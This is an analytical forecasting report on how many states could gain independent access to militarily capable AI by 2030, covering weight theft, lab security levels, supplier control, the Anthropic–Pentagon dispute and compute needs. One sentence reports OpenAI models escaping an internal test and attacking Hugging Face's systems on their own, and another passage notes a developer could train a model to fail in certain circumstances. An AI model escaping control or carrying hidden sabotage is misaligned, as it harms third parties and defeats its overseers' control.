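In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and warned that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a grade 5 operation.

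### How secure are the laboratories?

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) says that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably at security level 2 in December 2024, and Google perhaps at level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that frontier companies were at roughly level 3 by 2026. Both are outside judgments, and the companies keep many details of their security secret.

Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that networks isolated from the internet would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done less work on the physical security needed to match.

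Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, which the company thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. It doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level unilaterally. An earlier version promised protection against theft by states. While that version was in force, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that no other company claimed to want such protection and that Anthropic didn't seem on track to achieve it.

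Even level 4 would not reliably stop a grade 5 operation, and the first militarily decisive model would be an obvious target for one. AI may also make attacks cheaper. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped an internal test attacked Hugging Face's systems on their own (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). If AI can do most of the work of a hundred-person team, more states will be able to mount a grade 4 operation. Defenders will have AI too, but they have to close every route an attacker could use.

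### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. In Dean's more precise version of RAND's levels, a laboratory reaches a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching grade from stealing its weights within two months.

Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company worked with model weights, and that companies would tolerate this through 2025 because wide access made research easier. The companies would tighten security to level 3 in 2026, once their models began to speed up AI research and their lead over China became more valuable. China would still steal the best American model in early 2027. The American government would then step in, but raising security from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year.

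Dean also included spies in the forecast. He assumed that about 0.5 percent of employees with access to important secrets were passing them to the other side, roughly the rate among senior staff of the Manhattan Project, and expected the rate to reach 1 percent in 2026.

Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The poll is useful but probably biased, since people who attend such workshops are likely to worry about theft more than most of their colleagues.

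The forecast has a mixed record so far. Companies seem to have reached level 3 in 2026. But Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of the year, and Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing rival models in the autumn. He predicted the theft for early 2027. China may have less reason to attempt it than he assumed, because its companies can already copy much of what American models do through distillation. It would have more reason if American companies kept their best models private.

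### Known leaks, prosecutions and silence

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. One was a Meta model that leaked in 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a state, but both made the model's weights public.

Other lapses have exposed internal information or given people access to a model without exposing its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and an unauthorised group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives Anthropic's account of what is probably the same breach, in which contractors could reach the model for about two weeks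 but nobody took the weights. Anthropic said it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done so if the contractors had copied the weights.

The best-known prosecution involves technical secrets, not model weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies warned in September 2026 about distillation by six Chinese companies, not theft of weights.

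No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but this is weak evidence that none has. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear about only one such theft in five, then hearing nothing should lower the forecaster's estimate only to about 26 percent.

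The victim might not know about the theft either. Dean assumes that the American government would discover a Chinese theft within a month. That is optimistic, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A state can steal the methods for building a model instead of the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, which include training techniques, model designs and ways of preparing data. It draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts.

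Methods are much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to know the methods, discuss them and write them down. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to give away in a conversation at a party. The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. Dean says a one-kilobyte leak of secrets is about a million times smaller than two terabytes of weights, but it is two billion times smaller. Protecting methods against the most capable states could require companies to restrict researchers' travel and house them on site.

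A state can use stolen weights immediately, but it gets only one model, which becomes outdated. A model stolen in early 2029 would almost certainly not count under the near-leader version of the example question, and might not count under the fixed-level version either if defences had improved enough.

A thief that steals training methods can use them to build its own later models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers helped greatly to turn raw language models into useful assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had stolen this technique before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards, even though it would not have gained a model from the theft. The advantage lasts only until other researchers find the same technique or a better one.

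An actor that steals training methods still needs chips, data and engineers to use them. If stolen methods made a developer's training ten times more efficient, and the compute needed for a given capability was falling sixfold a year, the developer would gain about 15 months. That would greatly help a Chinese company with a large data centre but barely help a country without one. Stealing methods therefore mainly helps parties already close to training a capable model, whereas stealing weights can give such a model to a state that was far from training one.

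### From attempts to thefts

If each of *n* serious attempts has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The middle row describes a laboratory that defeats 95 percent of grade 4 attempts, which only just meets Dean's definition of level 4. Ten such attempts would still give a 40 percent chance of theft, and ten is a small number for states that can each run more than a hundred grade 4 operations a year.

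The chance of a successful theft also depends on the number of targets. In the central estimate, ten organisations can train a capable model by the end of 2030, before any further exclusions for export controls and sabotage. A thief who only needs a model that meets the fixed threshold can target whichever of them has the weakest security. The chance of success could therefore rise as more organisations become able to train such models, even if the leading laboratories become much harder to steal from.

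The same formula casts doubt on one of Dean's predictions. Dean expects that when the leading American company cuts the number of employees with important secrets from 200 to 100, the last Chinese spy there will lose access. If 1 percent of employees are spies, the chance that at least one has access is 87 percent with 200 employees and still 63 percent with 100.

Theft attempts are not independent. Ten attackers may all depend on the same software flaw, so they all get in or all fail. A lab that catches one intruder will usually strengthen its defences against the next. AI progress could also make every attacker better at once.

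When theft attempts face the same defences and no one knows how good those defences are, treating the attempts as independent overstates the chance of at least one theft and understates the chance of many. Suppose there are ten attempts, and the defences are equally likely to be strong, giving each attempt a 1 percent chance of success, or weak, giving each a 19 percent chance. The average chance of success is 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 49 percent, compared with 65 percent if every attempt independently had a 10 percent chance. The chance of four or more thefts is about 5 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the attempts were independent.

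### Which thefts change the count

China is the state most likely to steal a frontier model first. A theft by China would probably not raise the fixed-level count for 2030, because the central case already assumes Chinese developers will have trained a capable model by then, but it could add one to the near-leader count. If China were seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates it is now, a stolen copy of the latest American model would bring it inside the six-month window until the leader moved ahead again.

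A second thief is more likely to be a state that has strong cyber forces but couldn't train a capable model itself. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to RAND. That is far too little to train the first capable model in any of the three cases, but easily enough for several grade 4 operations. If North Korea stole a capable model, one more state would have one.

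A public leak could add far more states, because it would have the same effect as an open-weight release. If 40 states could use the model independently and had no other way to get it, a 5 percent chance of a leak would add two states to the expected count. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it private, including to avoid exposure and preserve its advantage. Criminals or disaffected employees might not have such reasons, and a state short of money might sell copies.

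### Illustrative values for theft by 2030

The estimates count only states that could not train a capable model themselves. They assume that no one publishes the weights of such a model by the end of 2030, because a state that can download one has little reason to steal it.

The central case has four such states, each making one serious attempt a year for two years. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, assuming the weakest holders of a capable model will still be below level 4. This gives each state a 19 percent chance of obtaining the weights, for an expected total of about 0.8 new holders. If all the attempts were independent, there would be a 43 percent chance that none succeeded.

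In the low case, laboratories' security is well past level 4 and states have only a year to act. In the high case, AI helps eight states make two attempts a year for three years, against laboratories whose security has barely improved. The chance of a public leak is a rougher judgment, based on the leaks in 2023 and 2024 and the assumption that companies will guard a militarily decisive model much more carefully.

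Some states that steal a frontier model might be unable to run or use it, so the number of new capable actors could be lower than the number of states that steal one.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model above the threshold | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| States that try to steal one and couldn't train their own | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Serious attempts by each | 1 | 2 | 6 |
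| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| **Expected new holders created by theft** | **0.04** | **0.8** | **5** |
| **Chance that a leak makes the weights public** | **1%** | **5%** | **15%** |

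## Deciding whether borrowed AI counts: national programmes, suppliers and laboratories

A state can also buy access to a capable model from a foreign company, without training, downloading or stealing one. Dozens of governments may do so by 2030. Whether to count them depends on whether they can act independently (*d* in the sum over candidates).

A practical test of independence is whether the holder could keep using the capability through a year of war that its supplier opposed. If the test covered only a few days, a customer could pass by striking before its supplier noticed, while a test of several decades would exclude almost everyone. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that no country except possibly China can become fully self-sufficient in AI. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese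 factories for most of its advanced chips.

### Four ways to hold a model

| Arrangement | What a hostile supplier could do | Passes the one-year test? |
|---|---|---|
| Own model on own chips | Very little | Yes |
| Own model on imported chips | Stop selling chips and spare parts | Yes, unless the seller can disable the chips remotely |
| Foreign open-weight model run at home | Stop publishing new versions | Yes, if the state controls the chips |
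| Foreign model reached over a network | Cut off access within minutes | No |

Imported chips keep working after the seller stops deliveries. If a tenth of a country's remaining chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would still have 90 percent of its capacity after one year and 59 percent after five. It could lose that capacity sooner if the chips needed regular permission from the seller to keep running. A seller might adapt the location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against smuggling to disable a customer's chips during a war.

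A foreign open-weight model carries a different risk, because its developer could have trained it to fail in certain circumstances, such as when someone uses it against the developer's country. Testing might not reveal this flaw. But the developer could not adjust it after release, so it would give the developer much less control than running a network service does.

### What a supplier can do

A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can monitor use, refuse requests, give worse answers or withhold newer versions. Refusals can cause trouble even when nobody intends them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and the agency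 needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene.

Degraded service is harder to notice than a refusal. If a supplier secretly switched a military customer to a weaker model, and the customer's success rate at finding flaws in enemy networks fell from 30 to 10 percent, the customer might conclude that the enemy had improved its defences.

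Suppliers' home governments can also interfere. In early 2025, according to Bego, the Trump administration threatened to turn off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network and briefly asked the imagery company Maxar to disable Ukraine's access to its imagery. It wanted Kyiv to sign a critical minerals deal. Later that year, after American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services. European governments now worry that Washington could disrupt software and maintenance for their American F-35 fighters.

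A supplier can also decide who gets a capability in the first place, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before giving the model to selected partners, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in the court order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it by around mid-April 2026, although President Trump had told every federal agency in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Foreign governments that Anthropic had not selected had no authorised way to use the model.

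This refusal didn't hold back other governments for long, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on cyber tests less than five months later. Refusal would matter far more if developers stopped releasing the weights of models that capable.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, notes that AI companies' safeguards are "discretionary". It also recommends that Washington use its lead in computing power to make access to American technology conditional on alignment with American security interests. A foreign customer that switched from one American company to another would therefore escape the first company's veto but not Washington's.

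### Sovereign AI programmes in 2026

Governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to bring at least part of the technology under national control. According to Bego, these programmes vary in ambition. China and, to a lesser extent, the European Union want their own capability in everything from chips to applications. Countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam have more limited aims, such as using cheap open models, buying from both American and Chinese suppliers, and keeping the systems most critical to national security under domestic control.

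France, Japan, India and South Korea lie between these extremes. All four still rely heavily on American-designed AI chips.

| Country | What it has | Other dependence | Military links |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a developer of large language models | American cloud companies | Push with Germany for European AI and defence technology |
| Japan | Subsidised cloud services, home-grown AI companies, a strong semiconductor industry | Foreign cloud and AI providers | Priority for research with both civil and military uses |
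| India | A growing technology sector, its own digital payment and identity systems | Military equipment from the United States, Russia and elsewhere | Technology fund and a programme to build up defence start-ups |
| South Korea | Leading makers of the memory used in AI chips, a large arms industry | Foreign frontier models | Close ties between civilian companies and the military |

France is the most likely of the four to train a capable model by the end of 2030. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that chip factories need, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. That is several times the $190 million that it would cost, in the central case, to match the first capable model by the end of 2030. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, estimate that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. France could therefore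 pass the fixed-level threshold within the two years that the central case allows, but would probably miss the near-leader threshold.

Europe's programmes look weaker once the servers they run on are considered. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and Bego reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have around 70 percent of the European cloud storage market. A government that runs a French model on an American company's cloud still has an American supplier. Partly for this reason, the Dutch defence ministry announced in 2026 that it would build its own cloud for classified data. But Bego expects some of Europe's military dependencies to take more than a decade to replace, so those would remain at the end of 2030.

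The one-year test doesn't account for a country's leverage over its supplier. If an American company cut off South Korea's access to its AI, South Korea could withhold the memory chips that American data centres need. The Netherlands could do the same with ASML's machines. Such leverage might deter a supplier, but it doesn't keep a model running if deterrence fails, so a country that fails the test shouldn't pass because of it.

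### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A state can also hold a closed model on servers that the model's developer doesn't control. The American military has used Claude this way, and its dispute with Anthropic has made unusually detailed evidence about the arrangement public.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for what AI would do for surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production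 Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, justified this in a memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It can update Claude only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

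The appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, citing the danger that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deliberate subversion, not for a company that openly enforces its contract.

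The rulings are legally compatible because the designation that Lin set aside rested on a statute with a narrower definition of risk. Neither is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote in November that the court probably would.

For a forecaster, the main difference between the courts is how far ahead they looked. Lin's findings concern the model the Pentagon already has, while the appeals court was worried about the next one. A one-year test depends mostly on the existing model. If Anthropic stopped cooperating tomorrow, the Pentagon could run its last copy of Claude for another year, provided its cloud companies still cooperated. After about six months, that copy would no longer be close to the leading model, but by then the Pentagon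 could probably have replaced it with another American company's model.

The appeals court's concern still applies over longer periods, because a developer could train a new model to refuse certain military tasks, and tests might not cover the rare situation in which it would refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the related complaint that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That weakens the case for singling out Anthropic, and means that every military using someone else's closed model has the same problem. The problem is worse for foreign governments, which can't threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act.

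### Is a laboratory an actor apart from its state?

To count separately, a laboratory would have to pass the independence test against its own government. It would have to keep using its AI to attack or coerce others for a year after that government had decided to stop it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand does not show that it could do this, because a laboratory can refuse to help with a war without being able to fight one itself.

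No American laboratory could wage its own war today, because its offices, staff and most of its data centres are within reach of American police. The courts gave Anthropic some protection in a dispute over contracts. But Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. A laboratory waging its own war could expect much less sympathy from the courts.

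Chinese laboratories are even less free to act alone. Under its policy of "civil–military fusion", the Chinese government expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces. Bego reports that DeepSeek's models already support some of the military's experiments with autonomous drones.

For the example question, a laboratory and its home state count as one actor. This rule is weakest over short periods, because a laboratory may have a capable model for months before anyone outside knows, and its leaders could do enormous harm in a week. A one-week test would suit a study of sudden coups or attacks better, and some laboratories might pass it. A company could also become hard to stop if it spread its data centres across several countries, especially if one of their governments depended on it.

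Counting countries instead of companies greatly reduces the number of holders. If four American companies, three Chinese ones and one French one can each train a capable model, the count falls from eight to three.

### Do allies count once or many times?

Allies count separately if each could use the AI without the others' consent. Analysts count nuclear powers the same way. Britain leases its Trident missiles from the United States and relies on American facilities to maintain them, but it can fire them without American permission, so analysts count it as a nuclear power. They don't count Germany or Italy, which host American nuclear bombs that only the American president can release.

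Suppose one member of a five-country alliance trains a capable model. It gives copies to two allies, which run them on their own chips, and the other two members use the model over a network. The alliance contains three capable actors, because only three members can run the model themselves. If the members had instead built a system that worked only when all five governments approved, the alliance would count as one actor. A shared data centre is harder to classify, because the host country could seize it. Only the host counts as a capable actor unless the other members have their own chips.

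Counting allies that share a model as separate actors overstates their independence, because they may share the model's flaws and will usually be on the same side in a war. Those links affect how dangerous a given number of actors is, but each government still makes its own decision.

### Rules and illustrative values for 2030

The example question needs four rules:

- A state counts if it could run the AI it holds on 31 December 2030 for another year with every foreign supplier against it. It doesn't have to be able to replace the model.
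- A state that can reach the AI only over a foreign network, or only on a foreign company's cloud, doesn't count.
- A laboratory counts with its home state unless it could keep operating for a year against that state's will.
- Allies count separately if each can act alone, and together if they can act only by joint consent.

A stolen copy passes if the thief controls the chips it runs on.

The values below start from the organisations left after chip controls and sabotage, which range from two, both American, in the low case to 95 across 20 countries in the high case. The number of borrowers is a rough judgment of how many other governments will buy access to a capable closed model. The central case assumes Washington lets two close allies keep copies on their own servers, and the high case assumes eight. These figures leave out theft and assume nobody publishes a capable model.

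If someone does publish such a model, any government can download it, and its independence depends on who controls the chips the model runs on. The last row gives the share of states running such a model at scale that would use chips they control. The rest would rely on foreign cloud companies.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations able to train a capable model, after exclusions | 2 | 8 | 95 |
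| Home states of those organisations | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Other states that borrow a closed model | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Borrowers that could keep using it for a year | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| **Independent states without theft or an open release** | **1** | **5** | **28** |
| Share of all states with access | 9% | 18% | 47% |
| **Independent share of states running an open-weight model** | **50%** | **70%** | **90%** |

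## Checking whether a holder can run enough AI

A state can have a capable model and control every chip it runs on, but still have too few chips to do much with it. In the sum over candidates, *r* is the probability that a party with a capable model can run it at scale. This filter removes few states that train their own models, but it can remove most of those that download, steal or receive a copy.

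### Why one copy is cheap and many are expensive

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running one copy takes only enough chips to hold its weights in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the figures for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its compressed weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and each of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so three chips can hold them.

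At first, a rack of chips can serve many more users without taking much longer. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory for every token they generate, but one reading can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, a rack of 72 chips takes only 1.4 times as long to generate 1,000 tokens each for 870 users as for 100. Beyond about 870 users, the rack is at full capacity, and serving more users requires more chips.

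A large fleet therefore costs much more than possession. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips each have the computing power of roughly 2.4 H100s. At that price, three of these chips and their share of the building cost about $350,000, and 50,000 cost about $6 billion.

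### Counting AI workers

The number of AI workers a holder can run at the same time is:

workers = chips × output per chip / output per worker

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 would produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, and adjusted the result to match tests on real hardware. Output depends heavily on the length of the context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier work that the model has to take into account. The chips would produce 6 billion tokens per second with a context of 25,000 tokens, which is typical for coding agents, but only 500 million with a context of 128,000.

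If each worker writes 35 tokens per second, one chip supports about 50 workers with the shorter context and four with the longer one.

| Holder | Chips | Workers with long context | Workers with shorter context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 420 | 5,000 |
| Middle power | 50,000 | 210,000 | 2.5 million |
| Leading state | 5 million | 21 million | 250 million |

These numbers may be much too high for a militarily decisive model, which will probably need more chips per agent than Kimi K2.6. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027. The estimate is 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, and 33 to 171 million for the leading closed models, which is at least 11 times fewer.

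The number of AI workers is also an imprecise measure of capacity. An AI worker that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, but only on tasks that AI can do. A holder can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. The same output could supply about 50 million copies running at human speed.

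### Who has the chips?

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, China about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, and everyone else the remaining 18 percent, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. If the American share of running chips was also 72 percent, the United States had about 11.5 million running, close to the figure for the leading state in the table.

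The remaining 18 percent comes to 3.6 million H100-equivalents. An equal split among 190 states would give each 19,000, but the real distribution is very uneven. Even Germany, Japan and France had only a marginal share of large AI clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 the United States will still have almost 70 percent of the world's computing power, China 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries 11 percent.

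The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the clusters. The data also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that these rented chips will equal 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from a million in 2026. That forecast came before the American rule of November 2026, and regardless of the rule, a state could lose access to rented chips at the start of a war.

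A country can run a lot of AI with a small share of the world's chips, as Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the site to stay far behind the largest American one until at least 2028. Horinger cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, some 60 percent more than at New Carlisle. But if its chips ran models as well as Blackwell chips with the same total computing power, Horinger could support between 145,000 and 1.7 million workers using Kimi K2.6, which is very small compared with America's workforce but very large for a cyberattack.

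The computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. If a small state's stock of chips grew at that rate, 100 chips at the end of 2026 would become the equivalent of 3,900 four years later. If the leader's stock grew just as fast, the small state would pass more thresholds set at a fixed amount of computing capacity without catching up to the leader.

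Raw computing power may also understate the lead of whoever has the newest chips. Running AI agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### Longer reasoning and falling prices

A holder with more chips can get better work out of the same model by letting it reason for longer. Barnett warns that longer reasoning could make a model dangerous without further training, though it might require so much compute that only large clusters could supply it.

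Longer reasoning takes more chip time because the model generates more tokens and each token takes more computation as the context grows. In the Kimi K2.6 estimates, going from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens of context cuts each chip's output by a factor of 12. A task that needed ten times as many tokens and the longer context would therefore take 120 times as much chip time. The real increase would usually be smaller, because the estimates assume that the model reprocesses its whole context for each request, whereas an agent can store and reuse much of that processing.

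A holder can also run many attempts and keep the best. This works well for finding software flaws, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. It works less well for a war plan, which nobody can fully test in advance.

Falling prices, however, make it easier for a holder to run enough AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a study of five tests in maths, science and games of skill, which found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a military task that cost $100 million in computing at the end of 2028 would cost about $600,000 at the end of 2030.

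A state with a single stolen model would not get the full discount, because much of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. If its only savings came from chips improving at their present rate, the task would still cost about $45 million. A state that could keep downloading better open-weight models would pay far less.

The best performance may become more expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. It expects the shortage to raise the price of frontier capabilities. The demand figures are rough because they mix small models with large ones, but the rental price of AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

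### What different military tasks need

Finding one software flaw takes little computing. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. Designing a single weapon may also take little computing, but the weapon would still have to be built.

A month-long blackout would take many such attacks. If an attacker made 10,000 attempts to break into a power system's equipment, at $1,000 each, the total would be $10 million, enough to rent about 500 Blackwell chips for six months at $2 per H100-hour. The attempts could cost far more than the Firefox ones, because power companies use equipment that an attacker can't easily buy and study, but most governments could still afford the total.

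Defending a country takes more AI workers than attacking one, because an attacker can choose its targets and the defender has to protect all of them. If 10,000 power companies, banks, hospitals and other organisations each needed 20 AI workers on constant watch, the total would be 200,000. That is nearly as many as the middle power in the table can run when each worker has a long context. Sharing work would reduce the total, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

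A military fighting a major war needs AI continuously and in many places. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to distant data centres and have to run models on their own hardware. A country with millions of chips in data centres could still have too few where its forces are fighting.

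Automated weapons research could use even more. For comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used roughly half its computing that year for research and training. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Weapons research might need less computing than OpenAI does, because it doesn't have to train frontier models and would often have to wait for physical tests.

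| Task | Rough need in Blackwell chips | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Find one software flaw or design one weapon | Tens, for days | Small groups |
| Black out a large country for a month | Hundreds to thousands, for months | Most governments |
| Defend a country's networks | Tens of thousands, continuously | Middle powers |
| Fight a major war or automate weapons research | Hundreds of thousands or more | A few leading states |

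The filter therefore affects the near-leader threshold much more than the fixed level of harm. A state with the leader's weights but a hundredth of its chips could probably still cause a blackout, but it could not plan, defend and do research on the leader's scale, so its AI would not match the leader's at military tasks overall. A decisive strategic advantage would require even more chips, and today only the United States clearly has enough to attempt one.

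Limits on how well AI workers can work together reduce the advantage of having more chips. Epoch AI argues that progress from millions of AI researchers may depend on how well they can divide a problem and recombine the results. If so, a state with a tenth of the leader's chips could do much more than a tenth of the leader's useful work. Better defences, however, could raise the number of chips an attacker needs to cause a given amount of harm, particularly if the defenders can run many more AI workers than the attacker.

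### Chips in wartime

A peacetime stock of chips may not survive a war. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes those centres obvious targets. A middle power with all 50,000 of its chips at one site could lose them all in a single strike. If it divided them equally among ten sites and lost three, it would still have 35,000.

Spreading chips across many sites is much easier for running models than for training them. A copy of Kimi K2.6 fits within one rack, and separate copies can work with little contact, whereas chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. A government would still have to guard, cool and power every site. It might need fewer chips for a surprise attack than for a long war, because it could do much of the work before anyone bombed its data centres.

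Requisitioning chips could make up for some or all of the losses. Epoch AI's central estimates put the five largest American frontier developers' total at about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the computing power running worldwide. Other businesses used most of the rest, for work such as recommending content and advertisements. An army that normally had 2 percent of its country's chips could run 25 times as many AI workers if it controlled half of them in a war.

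A government could not take all the civilian chips without hurting the banks, hospitals and weapons makers that depend on them. Seizing foreign-owned servers would be harder. A European government that took over an American company's data centre would have the chips but might lack the passwords, software and engineers to run them. A forecaster should therefore count the civilian chips that a government could take over and keep running, and subtract those it would expect to lose.

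### Illustrative values for 2030

In the central case, the fixed-level requirement is 1,000 of today's Blackwell chips or their equivalent, twice the number in the blackout example. They cost about $120 million now and would cost about $24 million at the end of 2030 if prices kept falling at the present rate. Many states could afford that, but fewer would have the chips installed and running on the forecast date. In the low case, stronger defences or a larger model raise the requirement tenfold. In the high case, efficient models cut it tenfold, and a well-funded armed group could meet it too, though the shares below cover only states.

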